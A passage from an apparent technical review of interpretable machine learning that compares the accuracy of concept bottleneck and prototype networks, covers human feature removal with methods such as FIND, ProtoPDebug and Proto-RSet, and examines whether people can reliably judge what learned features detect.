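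Lage and Doshi-Velez suggest using more flexible definitions or starting from concepts that predict better. They also found that a user's approval doesn't make a word useful for prediction. When they added words at random from the full Yelp lists, accuracy never reached that of their method, even though the simulated user would have accepted every word.

The topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, predicted Yelp ratings better than the accepted lists did, but its concepts were less faithful to their names. For example, its top words for food texture included "vegas". A model can evidently become more accurate by using concepts that match their names less closely.

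### Fixing the accuracy first

Another option is to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up. In a 2018 method, Lage and colleagues train hundreds of models and keep those above a chosen accuracy. They then look for the model whose outputs people can predict fastest. For each model they test, they show people some examples and time how long they take to work out what the model will answer. A shorter average time gives a better score. To run fewer user studies, the computer estimates the scores of untested models from those of similar ones and picks the most promising model to test next.

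On data about mushrooms, decision trees could reach an accuracy of 1, and the minimum allowed was 0.95. On census data, they could reach 0.83, and the minimum was 0.80. The method could therefore lose at most five points of accuracy on the mushrooms and three on the census data, as measured on the data used to select the models. People's response times fell as the search went on. The loss of accuracy can be limited in this way because people judge finished models, whose accuracy is already known, whereas Pan and Zhang's user judges units before anyone knows how accurate the finished network will be.

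### What concept bottlenecks lose on photographs

Concept bottleneck models, whose answers depend only on a list of named concepts, offer more recent figures for harder tasks.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, used an encoder, a network that turns a photograph into a list of numbers. A language model wrote phrases describing the classes, and a model trained on images and text scored how well each phrase fitted each photograph. A small network learned to predict these scores from the encoder's output, and a weighted sum of the predicted scores gave the class. For comparison, they trained a weighted sum directly on the encoder's output. ImageNet100 has 100 kinds of object, and Places365 has 365 kinds of place.

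| Images | Encoder | Model that scored the phrases | Guided by the unrestricted model? | Unrestricted accuracy | Bottleneck accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | ResNet-50 | SAIL | No | 91.30% | 82.27% | 9.03 |
| ImageNet100 | ResNet-50 | SAIL | Yes | 91.30% | 85.47% | 5.83 |
| ImageNet100 | ResNet-50 | SigLIP | Yes | 91.30% | 90.12% | 1.18 |
| ImageNet100 | Perception Encoder | SigLIP | Yes | 96.56% | 96.14% | 0.42 |
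| Places365 | ResNet-50 | SAIL | No | 47.33% | 33.64% | 13.69 |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 | SAIL | Yes | 47.33% | 35.44% | 11.89 |

Without guidance, the bottleneck model lost about a tenth of the correct answers on ImageNet100 and 29% on the harder Places365. In guided training, the bottleneck model also learned to imitate the unrestricted model's scores for all classes. This helped on both datasets, but a better phrase scorer helped more, and with the strongest encoder the gap almost disappeared. A good encoder can also more than make up for the restriction. The best bottleneck model for Places365 reached 54.64% accuracy, above the unrestricted result with the older ResNet-50.

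Using more concepts also improves accuracy, particularly on hard tasks. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compared models using 30, 50, 100 and all available concepts on five datasets. Accuracy rose only slightly overall as concepts were added, and most noticeably on Places365. On ImageNet, *FaCT* (2025) found that accuracy rises with the number of concepts active in each image, though people need to look at far fewer to understand a single class's score.

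*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that published accuracies for different bottleneck models are hard to compare because the models use different encoders and concept lists. Comparisons that keep the encoder fixed, like those in the table, are the most useful here.

### Accuracy that the concepts can't explain

A small gap is good news only if the model uses the concepts as named. Tapli and colleagues replaced the phrases with random strings of letters, and a common type of bottleneck model still classified more than 85% of the ImageNet100 photographs correctly. In that type, the concept scores are weighted sums of the encoder's output, and the class scores are weighted sums of the concept scores, which is equivalent to a single weighted sum. With enough concepts, the names make no difference because the last stage can undo whatever mixing the concept stage did, just as a network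 can recover *h* and *v* from *h* + *v* and *h* − *v*.

Tapli and colleagues fixed this by adding rectification between two layers of the concept stage, as in the models in the table. Random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points on ImageNet100. Accuracy was still about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes, so even meaningless concepts carried a lot of information about the answer. Researchers call this leakage. Tapli and colleagues warn that their guided models need further checks for it, so the gap of 0.42 points may partly reflect leakage. *Clarity* (2026) also argues that modern bottleneck models can become accurate by departing from the correct meanings of their concepts.

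The most thorough check is *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026). CUB is a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with human labels for attributes such as wing colour. Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers only the human labels for each photograph, and the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. Widely used concept models score above 70%. The gap is large, though 37.5% isn't a strict limit because the labels contain mistakes and record only yes or no.

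Much of it comes from how researchers train these models. To reduce noise, they usually give all photographs of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. A photograph then counts as showing "black legs" even if the legs are out of view. These shared labels match the labels for individual photographs only 82% of the time, yet the models match the shared labels about 95% of the time. The models can do this only by recognising the species and inferring its usual appearance.

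Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the photograph each concept detector could use. With the whole image, the concept scores contained enough information to identify 72% of the birds. This fell to 43% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels and 16% with patches of 9 by 9. Small patches hide real evidence, such as the shape of a wing, so not all of the drop is leakage. But even the detectors limited to 33-by-33 patches often used the wrong part of the bird. When they detected a concept about the head, their strongest response was near the head 80% of the time. For concepts about the body, it was near the body only 18% of the time, because the head is the best clue to the species. Training on the labels for individual photographs gave a better balance, with 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

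Pan and Zhang's user has an advantage here, because they could see from the feature maps that a supposed wing detector responds to the head, and reject it. But the maps aren't conclusive. In the MNIST network, each cell in the second-layer maps depends on a 16-by-16-pixel patch, about a third of the image, so a bright cell doesn't show exactly which strokes caused it.

The loop can also leak information through the strength of a unit's response. Suppose an accepted unit outputs 0.9 for the crossbar of a "4" and 1.1 for the top of a "7". The user sees a horizontal-line detector in both cases, but the next layer can use the difference to tell the digits apart. A simple test is to replace every value with "on" or "off", retrain the final weighted sum and see how much accuracy falls. When Saralajew and colleagues did this with models trained on labels for individual photographs, the accuracy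 obtainable from the concepts fell from 57% to 52% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and from 52% to 39% for a variant that also stores a hidden list of numbers for each concept. A drop would show how much the network relies on information that the unit's name leaves out, though this reliance isn't always a fault, since a faint line is different from a dark one.

### Text

The accuracy gap has nearly closed on one text task, sorting news stories by topic. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects concepts from the features of a sparse autoencoder, so the features are learned first and interpreted later, as in Pan and Zhang's loop. About 94 concepts reached 90.36% accuracy, 0.18 points below the unrestricted classifier they were meant to match. A weighted sum of all 31,477 features in the autoencoder reached 90.42%. An automated procedure scored the concepts' interpretability, so the result doesn't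 show that a person would have accepted all 94.

The accuracy loss also needs to be measured against a strong classifier, because comparison with a weak one can hide it. In another test on the same news stories, *AnyBottle* reached 70.50% accuracy with 30 concepts, slightly beating a classifier based on a smaller language model. But a weighted sum of all 9,710 available features reached 88.25%, almost 18 points higher.

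For models that write text, the main evidence comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds them. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) is a language model with eight billion parameters that can trace each word fragment it produces to concepts people can understand. The company reports performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times more data. Its *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved as the company increased computing power a thousandfold. This is evidence against an accuracy loss that grows until large interpretable models become useless. But both could improve while the model stayed a fixed distance behind an unrestricted one. Measuring the loss would require training two models on the same data with the same computing power, one with the concept layer and one without.

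## What happens when people remove features from a trained network?

People can also judge features after training instead of during it. The computer trains the whole network as usual, people remove the features they reject, and the computer adjusts what is left. In Pan and Zhang's loop, a rejected unit gets more training, but here it stops influencing the answer. Because the network is already trained, anyone can measure its accuracy before and after each removal.

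### Striking out features in a text classifier

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) had people remove features from trained networks that sort short texts into classes. Each network replaces every word with a fixed list of 300 numbers, called a word vector. Thirty channels then slide along the text, ten covering two words at a time, ten covering three and ten covering four. Each channel keeps only its highest response, so thirty numbers describe the text. Each class's score is a weighted sum of these numbers.

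To show what a channel detects, the computer collects the phrases that produced its highest response in each training text and draws them as a word cloud, with stronger phrases in larger type. One cloud contains "love love", "love my" and "loves his". This feature helps tell good reviews from bad ones, but not office products from toys. So ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at each cloud and chose the class it fitted, if any.

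The computer removes rejected features with a mask. The final layer computes

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b),

where f holds the thirty feature values, W the weights and b one constant per class. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Q is a table of the same shape as W, filled with ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. If people reject feature 7, the computer fills the seventh column of Q with zeros, so that feature 7 no longer affects any class. It then retrains the final layer on the original texts. With two classes, this layer has only 62 adjustable numbers. The 27,030 numbers in the channels stay as they were.

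The workers also check whether the final layer uses a feature sensibly, which Pan and Zhang's user never sees. In one restaurant-review network, some workers read a word cloud as positive, but the feature had a weight of 0.385 for "negative" and 0.209 for "positive".

### Do people's ratings track usefulness?

In the first experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on just 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews, so that some features would be poor. Workers' answers about the restaurant features scored from −2 to 2, depending on how well they agreed with how the network used the feature. The product task had four categories and a slightly different scoring rule. The researchers ranked the thirty features by average score and removed them in groups of ten.

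The table gives F1 scores averaged over three training runs. F1 combines the share of a class's texts that the network finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. A perfect score is 1. The last column is for a bidirectional LSTM, a different design that reads the text word by word in both directions.

| Features removed | Restaurants | Products | Restaurants, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
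| None | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Ten best rated | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 |
| Ten in the middle | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Ten worst rated | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 |
| Twenty best rated | 0.599 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Twenty worst rated | 0.705 | 0.754 | 0.769 |

In the convolutional networks, the features people rated highly were clearly the ones the network needed. The comparison removes the same number of features each time and changes only which ones, so it is close to the control missing from Pan and Zhang's tests. The small improvement from removing the worst-rated restaurant features could be chance, since scores varied by about 0.04 between runs. Ranking features by the size of their weights, which requires no human ratings, would have been a useful further comparison.

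The researchers learned almost nothing about the LSTM from the ratings. Removing its ten best-rated features changed the score by 0.001. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds people rated did not accurately show what these features respond to, which would make the ratings unreliable. The network also had many redundant features, so removing features had little effect whichever ones they chose.

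### Removing a bias

The second experiment used training data with a gender bias. One task was to decide from a short biography whether someone is a surgeon or a nurse. Networks learn to use gender as a clue, so they misclassify many female surgeons and male nurses. The other task was to detect abusive messages in a dataset where harmless texts about women often get labelled abusive.

The researchers measured bias by comparing each group's error rate with the overall rate. Suppose a network mistakes 10% of all surgeons for nurses, but 4% of the men and 22% of the women. The gap is |0.10 − 0.04| + |0.10 − 0.22| = 0.18. They calculated a second gap the same way for nurses mistaken for surgeons. In the abuse task, one gap covers harmless texts that the network flags, and the other covers abusive texts that it misses.

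| Task | Who chose the features | Average number removed | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Ten workers | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Surgeon or nurse | One strict annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not | Nobody | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive or not | Ten workers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
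| Abusive or not | One strict annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The workers' votes reduced the bias in the first task and increased it in the second. In both, the workers kept features that mixed gender with real evidence, such as "she supervises nursing students" or "these girls are terrible". They had been told not to treat gender words as evidence, but these phrases also contained words that fitted the class. In the abuse task, retraining may have made the bias worse, because the network then relied more on the mixed features that remained.

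The strict annotator removed every feature whose main phrases mentioned gender, whatever else they contained. This reduced both gaps in both tasks but lowered F1 by 0.040 in the abuse task. When annotators can only keep or remove a whole feature, removing a mixed one also discards its useful part.

Finer features are easier for people to judge. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find the features behind a classifier, built on a language model, that told professors from nurses. The classifier was trained on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The researchers switched off 55 features they judged irrelevant to profession, which removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. This worked as well as switching off the 55 features that a causal test linked most strongly to gender. However, the researchers made the judgments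 themselves and knew what bias to look for.

### Familiar and unfamiliar text

The third experiment tested whether removing features helps when a network is applied to a different kind of text. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using an old collection of online discussions. They then tested the networks on web pages about the same subjects. On the workers' advice, the researchers removed an average of 14.33 of the thirty features.

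F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the familiar discussions and rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. Many of the rejected features responded to the names of people who often wrote about atheism, such as Keith and Schneider. These names predict the class within the familiar discussions but are useless elsewhere.

A loss of accuracy on familiar data can therefore be a good sign. If the researchers had tested only on the old discussions, they would have concluded that the workers had damaged the network. But the effect depends on how many misleading clues the training data contains. The workers rejected only six features in networks trained to judge clothing reviews, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in favourable reviews. Removing the six features lowered F1 from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing reviews and raised it from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews.

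### Networks that compare images with examples

Much of the later work on removing features uses prototype networks, because their features come with pictures. A bird classifier of this type first passes a photograph through many convolutional layers, which produce a list of numbers for each region of the image. The network also stores prototypes, which are lists of the same length, often ten per species. It finds the region closest to each prototype and computes their similarity as

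ln(d² + 1) − ln(d² + ε),

where d is the distance between the two lists and ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for a perfect match, 2.4 when d² is 0.1 and 0.7 when d² is 1. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

During training, the computer periodically replaces each prototype with the list for the closest region in a training photograph of its species. Every prototype then corresponds to part of a photograph, so a person can see whether it shows a wing or a patch of sky. Sky is common because seabirds are often photographed against it.

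*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduced ProtoPDebug, a method for removing misleading prototypes. The user sees each prototype on the training images where it responds most strongly and can mark it as misleading or as especially good. The computer cuts out the marked regions, stores them in a "forbidden" or a "valid" set, and retrains the network with two extra penalties. One grows when any prototype of a species responds to a forbidden region, and the other when a prototype fails to respond to a valid one. The user then judges the new prototypes, and the process repeats until the user finds none misleading.

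In a test on five bird species, the researchers added coloured squares to the training images of three. With just one marked example of each square, the network did as well on clean test images as a network trained without the squares. An older method, which needs people to mark the irrelevant pixels in each image, did not match that network even when every training image was marked.

Natural backgrounds took more work to remove. After the user rejected tree branches for one species, the network started to rely on a chain that also appeared in the photographs. The user accepted every prototype after two rounds of corrections, and average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62. On chest X-rays, where networks often detect COVID-19 from marks left by the imaging process, F1 on images from other collections rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still far too low for reliable diagnosis.

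### Retraining after feedback

In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to predict human judgements, so that people had to make fewer of them. Six workers rated each example from 1 to 5, mainly by how much of the highlighted area lay on the bird. After training on the average ratings for 500 examples, the second network picked the better of two examples 90% of the time.

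Their method, R3, uses these predicted ratings to shift mediocre prototypes towards better regions and to replace the worst ones with randomly chosen regions that score well. It then retrains the whole network. In one bird classifier, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 50.4% when the prototypes changed and rose to 79.6% after retraining. Five of the six networks tested ended up more accurate than they were at the start.

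Accuracy fell temporarily because the other layers still suited the old prototypes. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability don't conflict in the long run. Their rating scale makes this more likely because it favors prototypes that focus on the bird, which is usually a good way to identify it. They also warn that a network may use texture or contrast in ways that help it predict but confuse people, and that people would give such features low ratings.

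Retraining can also bring back features that people removed. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to remove background features from networks that distinguish waterbirds from land birds. In the training photographs, most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land. The table shows each network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

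| Treatment | Prototype network | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | – |
| Removal and retraining on adjusted data | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removing features without retraining helped the prototype network slightly and harmed the bottleneck model. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this is because the prototype network had 100 to 200 features and could rely on those that remained, while the bottleneck had only 10 to 30. After ordinary retraining, the bottleneck replaced "beach" and "harbor" with "water", and "forest" with "bamboo". The background still helped predict the labels in the training data, so the model learned to use it again through related concepts.

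Their solution, CBDebug, uses the rejected features to adjust the training data. The computer records how strongly each rejected feature responds to each photograph. It then copies these records and shuffles the bird labels in the copy, which breaks the link between bird and background. Next, it trains a small model to tell the original records from the shuffled ones. If that model gives a photograph's record a probability η of coming from the shuffled copy, the photograph gets a weight of η/(1 − η) in retraining. A typical waterbird over water might have η = 0.2 and a weight of 0.25, while a waterbird over land might have η = 0.8 and a weight of 4. The computer also mixes rejected backgrounds into some typical photographs.

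Pan and Zhang's loop could likewise use rejected units to detect what the next round should avoid. But the gains are uneven, and the bottleneck's 51.9% has a standard deviation of 16.2 points across sessions.

### Choosing among equally good models

Retraining takes time, and the result may not respect the user's wishes. One alternative is to find many good networks in advance and let the user's removals narrow them down. A Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is close to the best. Guide Labs points out that even a perfect explanation of a trained network describes just one arbitrary member of this set. Another training run could produce an equally good network with different parts.

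Nobody can list every good neural network. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, made the problem manageable by fixing the prototypes and all the layers below them, so that only the final weights can vary. The loss then has a simple bowl shape, and near its lowest point it is approximately

loss(w) ≈ loss(w\*) + ½(w − w\*)ᵀH(w − w\*).

Here w is a list of final weights, w\* is the list with the lowest loss, and the matrix H describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. The lists whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on w\*. In most of the experiments, the limit was 10% above the lowest loss.

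Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which limits the choice of final weights to a flat slice through the ellipsoid of weights that are good enough. The slice is a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can then remove another prototype. If no point in the ellipsoid gives the prototype zero weight, no choice of final weights is good enough without it, and the program warns the user.

For example, suppose two prototypes have best weights of 3 and 2, the lowest loss is 0.50 and the limit is 0.55. Changing the weights by *a* and *b* raises the loss by 0.01*a*² + 0.018*ab* + 0.01*b*². Removing the first prototype makes *a* equal to −3. If the second weight stays the same, the loss rises by 0.09 to 0.59, which is above the limit. But if the second weight increases by 2.7, the loss rises by only 0.017 and stays below the limit. The two prototypes can partly replace each other, as two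 pictures of the same wing would. If the middle term were zero, the loss would rise by at least 0.09 whatever the second weight was, and the program would issue its warning.

This method, Proto-RSet, would need an enormous matrix if every prototype could affect every species. With 200 species and ten prototypes for each, there would be 400,000 weights and 160 billion entries in H. Donnelly and colleagues let each prototype count only towards its own species, which leaves 2,000 weights and 4 million entries. At four bytes per entry, that reduces the memory from 640 gigabytes to 16 megabytes. (Their own figures are eight times higher, apparently because they counted bits as bytes.)

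Computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of dataset and network, and each removal then took at most a few seconds. Test accuracy held up even when the researchers removed as many as 100 random prototypes. It held up equally well when they just deleted the prototypes and refitted the other final weights, as in *FIND*. The ellipsoid's advantages are therefore speed and the warning, rather than accuracy.

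### Thirty-one people and 1,509 prototypes

Donnelly and colleagues tested the program on a network with 1,509 prototypes for 200 bird species. They had added a coloured square to every training image of 100 species, using a different colour for each species. They asked people recruited online to remove the prototypes that focused on squares. Fifty-one people finished, and the researchers kept the 31 who found at least three of the 27 clearest cases and removed no more than two prototypes from images without a square.

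These 31 people removed an average of 80.8 prototypes each. Their sessions averaged 33.6 minutes, or about 1.3 seconds per prototype in the network. The researchers then used other methods to make the same removals.

| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Set to zero, then retrain the last layer with a penalty | 8.4 | −0.6 |

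The time comparison favours ProtoPDebug, because it handled all of a user's removals at once, while the time for Proto-RSet includes every update during a session. ProtoPDebug's average gain was 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 10.4, compared with a standard deviation of 0.7 for Proto-RSet. The last method in the table was nearly as accurate as Proto-RSet and took only four times as long, but its penalty discourages the use of removed prototypes without preventing it.

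Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that people may stop giving feedback if a system ignores it. They also recommend making changes easy to reverse. A mask honours the user's feedback and is easy to undo. In Pan and Zhang's loop, by contrast, a user who regretted accepting a first-layer unit would have to repeat all the work on the later layers.

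We can learn little from the study about harder judgements, since anyone can recognise a plain coloured square. Even so, users removed three times as many prototypes as the researchers had identified as clear cases. Accuracy barely changed, probably because the network had plenty of other prototypes to use.

### A feature the network could not lose

A network that sorted photographs of skin lesions into seven types used 21 prototypes, so it had fewer to spare. Donnelly and colleagues picked out ten that either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. After they removed nine of the ten, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%.

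The program warned against removing the tenth feature, which seemed to respond to the wrong part of the image. When the researchers overrode the warning and removed all ten, accuracy fell to 57.9%. Removing features that a person judges meaningless can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, and users can decide better if they know the likely loss beforehand. But the warning doesn't explain why the network needs the feature. It might carry real medical information from the surrounding skin, or it might reflect an accident of how clinics took the photographs. Measuring accuracy on photographs from the same collection can't distinguish these explanations, as the atheism experiment showed.

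The researchers then gave the network 25 more prototypes, taken from random regions of training images. Nine of these focused mostly on the background. With the extra prototypes available, the researchers could remove all ten original targets and the nine new ones, leaving 27 prototypes and an accuracy of 70.4%. The network needed some of the information in the tenth prototype, but other prototypes could provide an adequate substitute.

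Replacing or repairing a feature may therefore be better than deleting it. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets a user split a prototype that mixes two concepts. The computer collects image regions that show each concept alone, freezes the rest of the network and trains two new prototypes to replace the old one. This could help with mixed features like those the workers in *FIND* could not handle. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) connects named concepts to example images, which people can relabel, remove or add. Several concepts share the same examples, so one correction can fix more than one concept.

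*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to avoid retraining by estimating what the network's weights would have been if it had been trained without the deleted concepts. Like Proto-RSet, it uses the curvature of the loss near the trained weights, but it also adjusts the part of the network that detects the remaining concepts.

### The layers underneath

All these methods show people a single layer of features. In a prototype network, the convolutional layers below that layer do most of the computing. The picture of a wing shows which region the network matched, but not whether it matched the shape, the colour or the texture. In *FIND*, the word clouds contain only phrases from the training texts, and a channel may respond just as strongly to other phrases with similar word vectors.

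This may explain an odd result in the coloured-square study. Validation accuracy fell by half a point after the square detectors were removed, though it might have been expected to rise because the validation images had no squares. The detectors are presumably inactive on such images anyway, so removing them changes little. The harm happened earlier, when the lower layers learned to detect squares instead of the finer details of those 100 species, and new final weights cannot supply details that those layers never learned.

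Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, make a similar criticism of sets that vary only the final layer. If every model in the set shares a faulty detector, switching models can reduce the detector's influence but can't repair it. Their method therefore gives each model its own small changes to the lower layers. For a table of 384 by 384 weights, each model stores two narrow tables and adds their product to the original. At the setting used for animal photographs, the two narrow tables hold 6,144 numbers, compared with 147,456 in the full table. The researchers train ten models together and penalize them for detecting the same concepts in the same images.

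The resulting models were about equally accurate but used different evidence. One recognised beavers mainly by the absence of features such as stripes, while another used chewing teeth and a small body. A user who dislikes one model's reliance on "jungle" can choose another that uses it less. Feng and colleagues warn that this freedom also makes it easy to pick a model that supports a conclusion someone already wants, and suggest setting the selection criteria in advance.

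A chosen model should also still perform well after small changes in the data. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if someone changes *K* of *n* training examples, every model that met the loss limit before will still meet it once the limit is raised by an amount proportional to *K*/*n*. With 10 changes in 1,000 examples, that amount is small. The guarantee is much weaker when a misleading clue disappears from every image at once, which is what most of these removals are meant to prepare for.

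A user who can choose among models with different lower layers still compares them by their concepts and never sees the units underneath. Pan and Zhang's loop, by contrast, shows the user every hidden layer. A removal method could do the same by starting at the first layer, masking the units the user rejects, and retraining all the layers above before moving up to the next. After each layer, the user would learn how much the removals had reduced accuracy.

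## Can people tell which learned features are meaningful?

Pan and Zhang's method depends on the user's verdicts, but a "yes" can mean several things. Suppose a unit's map is bright along the crossbar of a "4". The user might be making any of these claims:

- "I see a pattern." The bright areas on the sample images have something in common.
- "I can name it." What they have in common is a horizontal line.
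- "The unit responds whenever the pattern occurs." It would also pick out horizontal lines in images the user hasn't seen.
- "The network uses the unit for that reason." The response makes "4" more likely because the image contains a horizontal line.

Feature maps on a few sample images are direct evidence only that a pattern exists. Naming the pattern adds little certainty because people often disagree about names, as Parikh and Grauman found. Claims about how the unit responds to unseen images and how the network uses it need separate tests.

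### Predicting a unit's response

If people understand a unit, they should be able to predict what it responds to. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with channels of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the channel.

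Experts did no better than lay people, so Pan and Zhang's user may not need special training. The number of examples mattered more, and accuracy was only 73% with a single strongly activating photograph. The type of picture matters too. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study of 174 people in which a newer way of generating synthetic images led to more correct answers than an older one.

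*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test on 767 units from nine image models and collected more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time. But the test photographs were the ones that activated each unit most and least out of a huge collection. With slightly less extreme test photographs, at the 99th percentile of a unit's responses, accuracy dropped sharply, and when the examples were synthetic it fell almost to chance. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly, but much less about how it usually responds.

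Even people's scores on the easy version of the test overstated what they understood. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit detects. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32. They could still rule out the wrong photograph because it resembled the examples that activated the unit least. If those examples all show corn, the answer is probably the photograph without corn, whatever the unit detects.

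Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests that people cannot pass by ruling out a wrong answer. In one, people click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to respond. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The team analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people to sparse-autoencoder features from six image models. In the clicking test, where 50 is chance and 100 is a click on the strongest response, the models' median scores ranged from 71 to 86. People could evidently locate many features they had just learned about.

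However, participants were poor judges of their own understanding. They were most confident about the features of the model DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, but DINOv2 came last both in the clicking test and in how well different people's descriptions agreed.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

A unit can also show one clear pattern on one set of examples and a different pattern on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, an early language model. The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with dates, and the top sentences from a collection of novels described people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these lists could confidently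 give the neuron a name that didn't fit the other two.

The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how each set had been chosen.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Strongest for a random mixture of neurons | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
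| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random mixtures of neurons looked as meaningful as the neurons themselves. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have similar internal values, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same cluster, so they share a topic even if the direction has no particular meaning. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the same direction points to a different cluster in each one. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

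MNIST users are partly protected from misnaming a unit because the network only processes digits. A pattern that holds for every digit is good enough there, even if the unit would respond to something else in photographs. But when an accepted detector from the concept pool is reused on a new dataset, nobody checks whether its old name still fits.

### Features that miss what they seem to detect

The texts that activate a feature most strongly show what it responds to, but not which relevant texts fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) measured how often such failures occur in the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they gave another language model 15 texts that activated the feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activate it.

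Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so the choice of texts does not explain the failures. About 6% of the features that looked clear were therefore unreliable detectors. The true share could be higher or lower, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that needed a long context.

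One known cause is feature absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra. The sparsity penalty is higher when both are active on an algebra text than when only one is, so training can make the mathematics feature stay inactive whenever the algebra feature is active. A person who looks at the mathematics feature's examples sees mathematics every time and has no reason to suspect that the feature misses algebra texts.

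Pan and Zhang's penalties could have a similar effect. Suppose the user has accepted a detector of the corner "∠", and a new unit is learning to detect horizontal lines. The corner contains a horizontal line, so the two units tend to respond in the same places. Training can reduce both penalties by stopping the new unit from responding at corners. The loop shows the user maps for a set of sample images, not just the strongest examples, so a careful user who checks the blank areas as well as the bright ones could notice a line with no response.

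### Hidden second meanings

A standard way to check a feature's description is to test whether it predicts the feature's responses to new inputs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, explain how a description can pass this check even if it misses one of the feature's two meanings. For example, a feature might respond to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of the words in a collection of texts, and someone might describe it as a Socrates detector. A random sample of 1,000 words has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of containing neither name. The description then correctly predicts no response to any word and gets a perfect score, even though it was never tested on either name.

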